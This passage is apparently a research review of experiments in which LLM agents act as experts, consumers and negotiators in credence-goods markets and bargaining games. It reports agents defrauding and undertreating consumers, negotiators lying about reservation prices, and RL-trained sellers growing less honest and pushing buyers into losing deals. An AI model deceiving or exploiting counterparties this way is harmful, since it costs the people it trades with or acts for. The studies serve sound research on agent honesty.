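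The other results give little reason to think that a blank prompt makes consumers accept anything. Without rules, consumers in the default market faced prices of {5,8} and all stayed out, as they did when experts were maximising their own payoff. Under liability, the default and own-payoff markets had the same average prices of {8,8}, and all consumers entered both. This is the only direct comparison at equal prices, and it is a weak test because entering was correct in both markets and even a highly suspicious consumer would have entered.

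A better experiment would show consumers fixed offers and change only the consumers' objective prompt. For example, half the consumers could be told to maximise their payoff and half given no objective, and each could choose between an expert at {3,6} and one at {3,7} under verifiability. A consumer who compares total prices would pick {3,6}, and one who compares markups would pick {3,7}. If consumers without an objective chose {3,6} more often than the others, that would be evidence that the missing objective made them more vulnerable.

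### Default experts cheat too

Without rules, GPT-5.1 experts with a blank prompt intended to cheat every consumer, as did experts told to maximise their own payoff. The blank-prompt experts also undertreated consumers under verifiability. Erlei found that default Claude experts, which also had no stated objective, often chose to defraud consumers.

This contrasts with Anthropic's suspicion that helpfulness training made its shopkeeping agent too generous. The settings could explain the contrast, since the shopkeeper talked to customers who asked for favours, while the experts saw only abstract players and numerical payoffs. A model may give discounts to a person in conversation and still maximise its score in what looks like a game.

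The wording of the blank prompt may also have encouraged this. In the template that Erlei and Meub print, the optional objective comes just before the sentence "Think about this objective when making your choices". If that sentence stayed when they removed the objective, default experts were told to think about an objective they had never been given. The preceding sentence would then have said that experts had no legal obligation to solve the consumer's problem, and an agent could reasonably take that as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

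Giving experts an explicit social objective changed their behaviour much more than leaving the prompt blank did. Most fraud by GPT-5.1 experts disappeared, whether they were told to care about fairness or to maximise the total payoff. Claude's response depended on the rule. Under verifiability, Claude experts told to care about fairness still undertreated about half the consumers with big problems. Under liability, those told to maximise the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging is consistent with that instruction, because a false bill moves money from the consumer to the expert without changing the total.

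Equal markups did not reliably protect consumers from selfish experts either. Erlei ran another version in which Claude experts maximising their own payoff served human consumers. When the experts also received data from earlier trades between people, they learned to post equal-markup prices of {4,8} under verifiability, but still undertreated consumers. The economic model's assumption that an indifferent expert will be honest fails for these agents, so a consumer agent that relied on markups alone would still have lost money.

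### How far the results reach

All 600 markets used one model, GPT-5.1. The 200 consumers in each condition were runs of that model with nearly the same prompt. Entry rates of zero or 100% show that the model responded consistently, but not how a mixture of agents from different companies would behave.

The prompts also told each agent to "pretend like you are a participant", stay in character and find a strategy for playing the game. A purchasing agent normally spends a principal's money on a described need, and the principal bears the loss. That might make an agent more careful, or it might make it try harder to complete the purchase. In the version with human consumers, Erlei told the Claude experts that they were earning money for a real person and that their choices affected other people's pay. Those experts still cheated, but they had explicit instructions to maximise their own side's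 payoff. The consumers in that version were all human, so it did not test how real stakes affect a purchasing agent.

Small changes in wording could also shift the prices, since Erlei notes that wording can affect uncertain decisions such as price-setting, while decisions about treatment and billing are mostly stable. Even a small shift matters in these markets. Under verifiability, for instance, an expert that lowered its price for the cheap treatment from 4 to 3 would move from {4,7}, the worst of the accepted offers, to {3,7}, the theoretical ideal.

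Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the other models he tried (Claude Opus, GPT-4o and several Llama models) had substantial difficulty following the game. GPT-5.1 came out about a year after that version of Sonnet and behaved very differently as a consumer. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer model, so it is unknown whether current agents would accept {4,7}, refuse it, or compare the markups before deciding.

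## Repeated markets and the comparison with people

Erlei and Meub also tested whether repeat business keeps language models honest. Each market lasted 16 rounds, and GPT-5.1 again played every role. They ran 15 markets in each condition, with the same four objective prompts as in the one-shot version. They compared markets without rules to markets under verifiability, and left out liability, which had already brought every consumer into the one-shot markets.

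Each agent received a running record of its own history. A consumer's record listed the prices it had seen, its choices and its earnings. Experts kept fixed labels in the conditions with reputation, but in the other conditions the experimenters shuffled the labels every round, so consumers could not recognise experts from earlier rounds.

### Lower prices, the same treatment

In the markets without rules, self-interested experts (those told to maximise their own payoff) opened with prices that put off nearly all consumers, then cut them over the first few rounds. Their price for the expensive treatment settled between about 4 and 6, and most consumers entered from round 4. The results were similar for default experts, who had no stated objective. Under verifiability, experts posted higher prices on average, and the offers that won customers were about 3 for the cheap treatment and roughly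 5 for the expensive one. Consumers nonetheless paid less, under 3 per visit against about 4 to 4.70 without rules, because experts could no longer charge the high price for the cheap treatment.

The treatment hardly improved. Self-interested experts undertreated at least 97% of their customers with big problems in every setting. Default experts undertreated at least 99% of such customers in three of the four settings, and 87% in the market without rules but with recognisable experts.

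Consumers who respond only to price give experts no reason to behave better. Suppose an expert charges 4.60 on every visit, about what default experts collected without rules. On a big problem, the expert earns 2.60 from the cheap treatment and loses 1.40 on the expensive one. Honesty therefore costs the expert 4 each time, which it can recover only if good work brings in visits that a cheat would not get. Consumers who go to the cheapest expert every round never provide those visits, and a cheat can use part of the 4 it saves to undercut an honest rival.

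Price competition also pushed prices so low that an expert who treated everyone correctly would barely break even. Under verifiability with reputation, the default experts who won customers posted average prices of about {2.9,5.2}, although the expensive treatment costs 6 to provide. Both sides would do better with honest treatment at {3,7}, where the expert earns 1 per visit and the consumer 5, than with undertreatment at {2.9,5.2}, where they earn about 0.9 and 2.1. But a consumer looking for low prices mainly notices the higher price of 7 for the expensive treatment.

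Consumers could still have punished cheating by leaving the market. A consumer whose problem remains unsolved loses money that round, so it can detect the undertreatment from its own record. But switching experts helps little when all four cheat, and many visits still end well because the cheap treatment solves every small problem. A consumer who pays 4.60 gains 5.40 on those visits.

Recognisable experts behaved slightly better. In Erlei and Meub's regressions, reputation lowered default experts' intended undertreatment by about 6 percentage points without rules and 4 points under verifiability. It changed self-interested experts' intended undertreatment by about 1 point at most.

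### What consumers earned

A consumer could always earn 1.6 per round by staying out. The table gives the average profit per consumer per round, including rounds in which consumers stayed out.

| Setting | With default experts | With self-interested experts |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, no reputation | 1.61 | 2.50 |
| No rules, reputation | 2.87 | 0.87 |
| Verifiability, no reputation | 1.33 | 1.93 |
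| Verifiability, reputation | 2.91 | 2.29 |

Consumers earned less in markets with default experts than in markets with self-interested ones when there was no reputation, but more when there was. In markets without rules, reputation seemed to help consumers greatly against default experts but to hurt them badly against self-interested ones. In the self-interested case, their profit fell to about half of what they could have earned by staying out of the market. Erlei and Meub conclude that the effects of reputation are ambiguous.

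Much of this pattern probably comes from the mix of problems that consumers happened to have. When an expert gives everyone the cheap treatment, each visit adds 5 − 2 = 3 to total income on average, however the two sides divide it, so four visits add 12. But in the default market with reputation and no rules, total income averaged 20.2 per round, even though experts undertreated 87% of big problems and one consumer in eight stayed out. With big and small problems equally likely, that behaviour should have produced about 12.7.

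The reported prices, profits and undertreatment rates are consistent only if about 27% of the visiting consumers in that condition had a big problem, instead of the intended 50%. Erlei and Meub's regressions also suggest that big problems were less common than intended. If each consumer had a 50% chance of a big problem, at least one of the four should have one in 15 rounds out of 16. In the default markets without rules, the number of observations implies that this happened in only about 12 out of 16. Each condition involved 960 consumer-rounds, so if every draw were independent, the share would rarely differ from 50% by more than 3 points. The published tables do not list the problems drawn, so the cause is unclear.

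It is possible to recalculate consumers' profits for an even mix of problems, keeping the reported entry rates, prices and undertreatment rates.

| Setting | Big problems, default market | Recalculated profit | Big problems, self-interested market | Recalculated profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, no reputation | 37% | 0.64 | 31% | 1.24 |
| No rules, reputation | 27% | 1.11 | 52% | 1.05 |
| Verifiability, no reputation | 60% | 2.29 | 55% | 2.38 |
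| Verifiability, reputation | 42% | 2.14 | 48% | 2.14 |

Most of the large swings disappear. When there are no rules, reputation still helps consumers somewhat against default experts, because 13% of big problems were treated properly. In the other three comparisons, reputation makes consumers slightly worse off, mainly because prices were a little higher. Default experts are clearly worse for consumers than self-interested ones only when there are no rules and no reputation, because they charged more then (4.66 on average, against 3.95).

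The rules matter more than either reputation or the objective prompt. Without rules, all four recalculated profits are below the 1.6 that consumers get by staying out. A visit to a default expert without reputation was worth about 0.35, so consumers who entered lost about 1.25 to exploitation. Under verifiability, all four profits are above 1.6. Experts undertreated nearly every big problem, but consumers were right to enter because they paid only the price of the cheap treatment, which was low enough to make up for the undertreatment.

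Erlei and Meub report that verifiability often lowered total income. Their clearest case is the default market without reputation, where income per round was 14.6 without rules and 8.0 under verifiability. With an even mix of problems, verifiability would instead raise income, from about 10.7 to about 11.9.

The recalculation assumes that agents would have behaved the same way with a fair mix of problems, but consumers might have left if they had met more failures. Consumers in the default market with reputation met so few failures that they had little chance to find out which experts cheated, so this market is a weak test of reputation.

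Consumers earned much more when experts had a social objective. Their earnings were between 4.0 and 5.6 per round with experts told to care about fairness, and between 4.9 and 6.4 with experts told to maximise the total payoff. The experts told to care about fairness rarely undertreated anyone but overtreated between a quarter and two fifths of small problems. Those told to maximise the total payoff lost money without rules and made only about 0.3 per round under verifiability.

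Under verifiability, fairness-minded experts earned more than self-interested ones (0.85 against 0.54 without reputation, and 1.15 against 0.85 with it). Erlei and Meub see this as a possible reason for sellers to deploy considerate agents. But all four experts in a market had the same objective, so fairness-minded experts charging 5.80 never competed with cheats charging 2.70, who would probably have attracted the consumers who choose by price.

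### How people traded in the same market

Dulleck and colleagues ran these four settings with students, using 48 participants in each and markets that also lasted 16 rounds. The next table compares the students with the default agents. An active expert is one with at least one customer. The agents' profits are the recalculated ones, while the students' profits are as reported, because the same calculation reproduces them to within about 0.15.

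| People / default agents | No rules, no reputation | No rules, reputation | Verifiability, no reputation | Verifiability, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers who entered | 73% / 77% | 85% / 88% | 88% / 99% | 93% / over 99% |
| Average price paid | 5.35 / 4.66 | 5.80 / 4.63 | 5.19 / 2.70 | 5.58 / 2.89 |
| Big problems undertreated | 73% / over 99% | 64% / 87% | 53% / 100% | 36% / 99% |
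| Customers per active expert | 1.5 / 3.0 | 1.5 / 3.1 | 1.6 / 3.4 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Consumer profit | 1.21 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 1.11 | 2.18 / 2.29 | 2.59 / 2.14 |

Under verifiability, the students paid almost twice as much as the agents but got much better treatment, so the two differences roughly cancelled out for consumers. Without rules, human consumers also earned less than their outside option, so paying too much for bad treatment is not unique to language models.

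People differed more from one another than the agents did. In a version without rules, where each consumer faced a single randomly assigned seller, Dulleck and colleagues found that 27% of human sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, while 29% always provided the cheap one. Nearly all GPT-5.1 experts with the same prompt behaved alike, so there were almost no honest ones for a consumer to find.

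Human consumers also reacted to bad experiences. In markets with a single assigned seller and no liability, they bought in 57% of rounds after a successful treatment and in 32% after an undertreatment. Where they could choose among sellers, they also followed price, but less strictly. Without rules or reputation, they made 68% of their purchases from a seller with the lowest high price. Under verifiability, where the lowest high price may signal undertreatment, the share was 52%.

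The agents' purchases were far more concentrated, with about three of the four consumers typically choosing the same expert. This may be partly because all four were copies of GPT-5.1, which tend to make the same decision when they see the same prices. Purchases might be less concentrated in a market with agents from several companies.

The human sellers also had less reason to cut prices, because they earned 1.6 in any round without customers. A seller who cheated a single customer at a price of 3 made only 1, which was less than they would have earned with no customers. The simulated sellers earned nothing without customers, so even a profit of 1 was worth competing for. Erlei and Meub doubt that this difference mattered much, since their agents often ignored outside options, for instance by selling at a loss. The difference could still explain part of the gap in prices.

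Erlei and Meub also describe verifiability as a consistent and strong benefit to people, but Dulleck and colleagues conclude that it had at best a minor effect across all their markets, including those without competition. They also found that adding reputation to competition changed almost nothing, except that it increased trade when there were no rules.

### Why the efficiency scores mislead

Erlei and Meub also compare people and agents by efficiency, the share of the possible gain from trade that a market achieves. Without rules or reputation, efficiency was 0.13 for the students and 0.47 for the default agents, but total income was nearly the same, at 14.3 per round for the students and 14.6 for the agents.

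The scores differ because they are measured from different baselines. If nobody trades in the student market, all eight participants earn 1.6, for a total of 12.8. In the simulated market, only the four consumers earn this, for a total of 6.4. The maximum is 24 in both cases. The students' score is (14.3 − 12.8) / (24 − 12.8) = 0.13, and the agents' score is (14.6 − 6.4) / (24 − 6.4) = 0.47. Erlei and Meub disclose the difference in outside options in a footnote and a table note, but still conclude that agents often outperform people.

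A fairer comparison applies the agents' baseline to both groups and removes the students' earnings from sellers' outside options. Dulleck and colleagues counted one seller's outside option for each consumer who stayed out. Without rules or reputation, an average of 1.08 consumers stayed out, so these outside options added about 1.7 to total income. Subtracting that amount leaves 12.6, for a score of 0.35. The last column also corrects the agents' scores for the uneven mix of problems.

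| Setting | People, reported | People, agents' baseline | Default agents, reported | Default agents, even mix of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, no reputation | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| No rules, reputation | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Verifiability, no reputation | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Verifiability, reputation | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

After both corrections, people did better than default agents in all four settings. The gap was small where there were no rules but consumers could recognise experts, and largest under verifiability with reputation. The agents' low prices protected consumers from much of the damage but could not restore the value lost when experts left big problems unsolved.

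### People facing a model

Besides the Claude-only simulations, Erlei ran one-shot experiments with people recruited online in the United States. About 300 played experts and 305 played consumers in human-only markets. About 600 others played consumers facing experts run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to maximise a human owner's payoff. Each person made decisions under three conditions: no rules, verifiability and liability. To take part, people had to pass a comprehension test, which about 60% failed.

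The table shows the total earnings of the four consumers, followed by those of the four experts. Four consumers who stayed out of the market would earn 6.4 in total. The middle column uses Claude experts without data from earlier trades, and the last uses Claude experts with either a blank or an own-payoff prompt.

| Rules | People only | Claude experts, human consumers | Claude only |
|---|---|---|---|
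| No rules | 7.4 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 | 6.4 / 0 |
| Verifiability | 8.6 / 3.2 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 6.4 / 0 |
| Liability | 10.1 / 5.2 | 7.6 / 12.4 | 12 / 12 |

Without liability, human consumers gained by trusting human experts and lost by trusting Claude. Claude consumers avoided that loss by staying out, but they also missed the gains people made with each other. Erlei repeated the comparison of human and Claude experts using the same mix of big and small problems for both. Without rules, replacing human experts with Claude lowered each consumer group's earnings by about 4.5 and raised the experts' by only about 1.2.

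These human experts were much more honest than the students. Only 15–20% chose to overcharge, and about 30% intended to cheat at least one of their four potential consumers. When the students traded without rules or reputation, sellers overcharged in 79% of the cases where they could. The measures differ, since Erlei counted the intentions of all experts and Dulleck and colleagues counted what happened to actual customers. Still, the gap is large enough that any comparison between agents and people depends heavily on which group of people is used.

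Human consumers trusted Claude experts less than human experts. Without rules, 66% approached a human expert, but 44–50% approached a Claude expert, depending on what data Claude had received. Under liability, where trust matters little, the rates were nearly identical at 77–78%.

Under verifiability, people also responded to equal markups. Significantly more of them approached the Claude experts that had learned from human trades to post {4,8} than those that posted {4,7}, even though the expensive treatment cost more at {4,8}. The 67% rate for the {4,8} experts matched the rate for human experts. These people followed the markup rule, which GPT-5.1 consumers failed to do, but they did not benefit because the experts undertreated them anyway.

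### Disclosing a seller's objective

Erlei's last experiment let human experts decide whether to delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude. In one version, Claude always maximised the expert's payoff. In the other, experts who delegated could pick one of the four objective prompts. Another 610 people then chose among the experts. All of them could see which experts had delegated, but only some could see the model's objective.

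A large majority of experts delegated, and more did so when they could choose the objective. Most of those who could choose picked their own payoff or the total payoff, while about 20% picked fairness. They chose without knowing that consumers might see their choice, so they were not trying to attract consumers.

Self-interested models attracted more consumers when their objectives were hidden. Without rules, a self-interested Claude expert posted prices of {3,5}, lower than those of most human experts. It always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5, so a visit was worth zero on average, but the low prices still attracted people. When experts could choose objectives but consumers could not see them, 53% of consumers went to a self-interested model and 20% to one that maximised the total payoff. When consumers could see the objectives, the shares were 11% and 58%, even though the model maximising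 the total payoff charged {4,8}.

The average earnings per person without rules show who gained from disclosure. The last column gives total income as a share of the maximum.

| Claude's objective | Consumer | Expert | Share of maximum income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chooses, disclosed | 2.9 | 1.5 | 74% |
| Expert chooses, hidden | 1.7 | 1.4 | 52% |
| Always self-interested, disclosed | 2.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
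| Always self-interested, hidden | 1.2 | 1.9 | 51% |

When every model was selfish, disclosure warned people off, and the share who entered fell from 70% to 56%. When experts could choose the objective, disclosure helped people find the considerate models, and the share rose from 66% to 80%. Total income rose only in the second case, because a warning can do no more than prevent a bad visit.

Without rules, experts earned the most when their models were selfish and consumers didn't know it, so sellers have little reason to disclose their models' objectives voluntarily. Under verifiability, experts earned the most when they could choose an objective and consumers could see it. Under liability, disclosure made no significant difference to efficiency, because consumers were already guaranteed a solution.

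The consumers in this experiment were people, and whether a purchasing agent would use the information as well is untested. They could also rely on the disclosures because the experimenter controlled both the model's prompt and what consumers saw. A real seller could advertise a model instructed to consider the customer's interests and run a different one. Erlei therefore argues that disclosure needs enforcement, since otherwise every seller would advertise such a model and consumers would learn nothing from the claim.

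## Bargaining experiments with private information

The agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested could talk to each other, unlike the sellers in the credence goods markets. A buyer and a seller bargained over a cheap household item, and sometimes one side had more information than the other. Another model then rated how honest the informed side was and how readily the uninformed side believed it.

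### The bargaining game

Each agent's prompt gives it a reservation price, at which it can always trade on the open market if the bargaining fails. For a six-pack of bottled water, the seller's reservation price is a random amount between $2.75 and $3.88, and the buyer's is a random amount between $3.88 and $5.00, so there is always a price that benefits both. The gap between the two reservation prices is the surplus that the two sides can divide.

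In each round, both agents write a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two. If six rounds pass without a deal, neither gains anything.

In the four information conditions, both agents knew both reservation prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. An uninformed agent knew its own reservation price and the range of possible values for the other's. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, each bargaining against a copy of itself. With ten items, four conditions and eight repetitions, each model played 320 negotiations.

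Each agent's prompt contains a short persona rather than an instruction to maximise its payoff. The buyer of a bag of rice is "willing to pay a bit for convenience", and the seller wants "a modest profit". These agents are close to default agents, though their personas hint at mild goals. No version of the experiment used an explicit objective prompt, so it can't show whether one would make agents harder to exploit.

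The stakes were also low. All ten items had reservation prices of $5 or less, and agents remembered nothing from one negotiation to the next, so a seller that lied about its costs didn't risk losing a repeat customer. Agents might bargain differently over more expensive items, or with a supplier they expect to meet again.

### Why theory favours the informed side

When neither side has private information, the usual benchmark is an equal split of the surplus. This follows from the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the surplus is S and the buyer gains x, the seller gains S − x, and the product x(S − x) is largest when x is half of S.

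Private information should give whoever has it a larger share of the surplus. In the simplest case, the seller can make one final offer. Suppose the seller's reservation price for the water is $3.03 and the buyer's is $4.88, a surplus of $1.85. A seller who knows the buyer's limit can ask for $4.87 and take all but one cent of the surplus.

A seller who knows only that the buyer's limit is between $3.88 and $5.00 has to weigh a higher price against the risk of refusal. If it asks for a price a in that range, the buyer accepts with probability (5.00 − a)/1.12, and the seller then gains a − 3.03. The seller's expected gain is highest when it asks for about $4.02. This buyer would accept that price, so the seller would gain $0.99 and, because it doesn't know the buyer's limit, leave the buyer $0.86, almost half the surplus.

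The prediction is weaker under the experiment's rules because neither side can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the last round, if each side expects the other to name $4.10, neither gains by naming anything else, and the same is true of many other prices. A large share for the informed side is therefore a reasonable benchmark, but theory also allows other outcomes.

### One trade in numbers

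The reservation prices of $3.03 and $4.88 come from a negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The buyer knew both prices, and the seller knew only its own.

| Round | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.50 | $4.75 |
| 2 | $3.80 | $4.40 |
| 3 | $4.10 | $4.10 |

At $4.10, the buyer gained $0.78 and the seller gained $1.07, or 42% and 58% of the surplus. An equal split would have put the price at about $3.96.

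In the second round, the buyer said it could find the water at most stores "for well under $4", although its real alternative was to pay $4.88. The seller did not challenge this claim. The buyer was better informed and misled the seller, yet it still got the smaller share. It had given away much of its advantage by opening with a bid $0.47 above a price it knew the seller could accept.

### The uninformed side did better

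The same thing happened with all five models. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus. The seller received the rest, except in the few negotiations that ended without a deal.

| Model | Both informed | Only the seller informed | Only the buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% | 52% |
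| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

Sellers who learned the buyer's reservation price got 15–19 percentage points less of the surplus than sellers in negotiations where neither side knew the other's price. Buyers who learned the seller's reservation price got 6–21 points less than buyers in those same negotiations.

In one passage, Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the opposite effect, writing that concessions by uninformed agents moved the price against those agents. Their definition of the conditions also appears to swap the labels, so that "seller-unaware" refers to a seller who knows both prices. If the experiment had followed that definition, the results would agree with the theory.

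However, the prompts in the paper's appendix match the labels, not the definition. The transcripts also support the labels. In a "seller-unaware" negotiation over rice, the seller opened at $2.65 when the buyer's limit was $2.58, and a seller who knew that limit would have had little reason to ask for more. The main result therefore probably holds, and the passage about concessions is probably a mistake.

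### Opening offers may explain it

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opens with an extreme number, which acts as an anchor and draws the informed side's later offers towards it. This could happen, for example, if each agent opens with the best price it believes possible and the two then meet in the middle.

An uninformed water seller would open at $5.00, the highest the buyer's limit could be. An informed buyer would open at the seller's actual reservation price, which averages $3.31. They would meet halfway, at about $4.16. Since the buyer's limit averages $4.44, the seller would gain about $0.84 and the buyer about $0.28, a split of 75% to 25%. If both sides were informed, or neither was, the same rule would give an equal split on average. The actual results are less lopsided but broadly follow this pattern. On this account, an informed agent does worse because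 it is less likely to open with a price the other side could never accept.

The transcripts are consistent with this explanation. In a negotiation over bread, an uninformed seller privately planned to "open high near the top of the buyer's prior range". The paper prints five complete or abridged trades between untrained agents over low-priced items, and in each the final price was within 10 cents of the midpoint between the two opening offers. Four of these trades were chosen for their extreme honesty or credulity ratings, so they may not be typical. The experiment also did not vary the opening offers independently, which would test the explanation directly.

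*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) offers partial support from a separate experiment, in which agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the model and the warranty. Each side's score ran from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract. When only the seller saw a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's decline is small enough to be chance, but the information clearly did not help the seller. When only the buyer saw a list of the seller's priorities, neither score changed much, so being uninformed did not give sellers an advantage in this experiment.

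The agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly in their private reasoning, but then conceded on those points without getting much in return. The final price was far more closely tied to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price. Requiring agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return did not make the deals more efficient.

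Models can exploit information about a counterparty when the rules make it easy. Erdogan and colleagues tested a game with only two messages, an offer and a reply. When sellers made the offer, they gained more with all ten models if told the buyer's exact value than if both sides knew only whether a profitable price existed. When buyers made the offer, the same information did not help sellers with nine of the ten models. These results fit the theory of final offers. Erdogan and colleagues also told their agents to maximise their own gains, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

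### Misleading claims and mild credulity

GPT-5.2 rated honesty and credulity from 0 to 4 in every negotiation where at least one side was uninformed. Its input was the conversation and both reservation prices. An honesty score of 0 means an outright lie about the reservation price, 1 means misleading claims, and 2 means withholding information without misleading anyone. For credulity, 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

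When only one side was informed, its honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, and the uninformed side's credulity averaged between 2.3 and 2.7. When neither side was informed, credulity was mostly below 2. Informed agents therefore regularly misled their counterparties, who were somewhat too trusting, yet the uninformed side took the larger share of the surplus.

An uninformed buyer who got 70% of the surplus might still have got 80% by doubting the seller more. The experiment can't rule this out because it did not vary credulity while holding everything else constant. It does show that a high credulity score is not evidence of a financial loss.

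Timing also makes it hard to link a particular lie to a price. In the bread negotiation, the seller said it couldn't go below $2.30, although its reservation price was $1.32. The deal closed at $2.30 in that same round, but both agents named their prices simultaneously, so the buyer chose its bid before reading the claim. The seller's earlier statement that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time" could have influenced the buyer, who got only 26% of the surplus.

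True statements could be just as ineffective. A GPT-5.2 agent selling bananas revealed its true minimum price of $1.20. The buyer had just bid $1.40, but in the next round it raised its bid to $1.55 and paid that.

Erdogan and colleagues found that challenging a claim can lead to a better deal. In their experiment on trading bundles of goods, GPT-5.1 claimed that no trade could benefit both sides, but a Gemini agent disputed this and secured the exchange with the largest possible total gain.

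The ratings come from a single model, which also judged negotiations between copies of itself. The judge's instructions identified the informed side, which may have affected how it read ambiguous remarks. The scores are more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring exactly how dishonest an agent was.

### Training agents for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to repeat the behaviour that earned the highest reward. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each adjustment. In some runs they trained only the buyer or only the seller, and the other side was an untrained copy.

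The paper measures prices on a scale where 0 is the seller's reservation price and 1 is the buyer's. Training the buyer while the seller was uninformed lowered the price by about 0.45 and the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35. The next table shows the effects of training the seller while the buyer was uninformed.

| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | +0.35 | +0.47 |
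| Buyer's gain, as a share of the surplus | −0.51 | −0.66 |
| Seller's gain, as a share of the surplus | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | −13 points | −28 points |
| Seller's honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |
| Buyer's credulity score | +0.46 | No clear change |

The seller trained with CISPO sold at an average price of 1.025, slightly above the buyer's reservation price. Buyers' average share of the surplus fell from 0.63 before the seller's training to −0.03 afterwards, so on average they would have done better to refuse the deal and buy on the open market.

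This is the clearest case of exploitation in the study, because a buyer that pays more than its reservation price would have done better by walking away, which it could always do. It loses at least the difference between the two prices. An uneven split alone doesn't prove exploitation. The change can also be attributed to the seller's training, because the buyer was the same model throughout and both versions of the seller faced the same items and reservation prices.

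The reward encouraged this behaviour. A seller earned a reward of 1 for selling at exactly the buyer's reservation price and more than 1 for selling above it, with no penalty for the buyer's loss. But the CISPO seller overreached and lost so many deals that its own gain rose less than the GRPO seller's.

The gains in the table are approximate. Each completed deal divides the whole surplus between buyer and seller, so the changes in their gains should add up to the value of the lost deals. For CISPO, they add up to −0.48, but the lost deals account for only −0.28.

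The buyers seem to lose money more because they give way under pressure or lose track of their own limits than because they trust the seller too much. The CISPO seller did the most damage without a clear change in the buyer's credulity, while the GRPO seller made the buyer much more credulous but did less damage. Under these rules, the buyer trades at a loss only if it bids above its own reservation price, and it can avoid doing so without knowing anything about the seller or judging its claims.

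In one negotiation over salt, a single trained version of the model played both buyer and seller. The seller still used bland language, saying it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties", and asked for $7.00. The buyer could have bought the salt elsewhere for $6.17 but agreed to $6.50 in the second round, losing $0.33. The judge gave the seller 0 for honesty. Because the judge could see the offers and the true prices, some of the measured fall in honesty may reflect greedier offers rather than more false statements.

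Splits were also unequal when one model was trained to play both roles. When trained copies bargained with each other, prices mostly moved in the seller's favour. In the conditions where one side was uninformed, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, so some of the available surplus went to neither side.

A different reward might avoid some of this. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a training method that rewards task success and penalizes deception.

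### Would a stronger buyer have refused?

The buyers that lost money were small models with reasoning switched off. In the salt negotiation, the untrained buyer opened by offering its full reservation price. A stronger model might not have accepted a loss, and a larger experiment suggests that most would refuse.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over wholesale contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and the seller did not. Liang and Xu instructed both agents to reject contracts with a negative expected profit. When each model bargained with itself, models in the weakest tier still agreed to such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older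 models that don't reason before answering.

Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers, even though the buyers had the private information. A seller only had to compare the payment with its costs, whereas a buyer had to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand. The buyers' errors therefore don't show that the sellers deceived them.

Erdogan and colleagues found that even a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9% of price negotiations when it had no information about the other side beyond a general range. It never did so when it knew the other side's exact reservation price.

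No one has tested the CISPO seller against a leading model, but results from another trained negotiator suggest that a strong buyer could get a poor share of the surplus even if it refused every losing deal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model trained on economic rewards captured more than twice the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4. The trained model also did well against stronger counterparties that it had not met in training.

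### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In most of these experiments, each model faced a copy of itself. Real counterparties will often use different models, and the weaker agent's principal may then do worse. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, as buyers and sellers of real products such as electronics and cars. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The average discount depended more on which model was selling than on which was buying. It varied by 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

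Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. A spending limit meant as a safeguard can apparently make an agent bargain less hard.

Liang and Xu found a similar advantage for the stronger model among OpenAI's models. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35% of the surplus against a GPT-5.2 seller. With the roles reversed, the GPT-5.2 buyer got 52%.

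General ability was a poor predictor of bargaining results across companies. Alibaba's strongest model in the study, Qwen3-Max, kept only 21% of the surplus when it sold to Gemini 3 Pro and 34% when it sold to GPT-5.2. When it bargained with itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, and the model's weakness at selling could easily have been mistaken for skill at buying.

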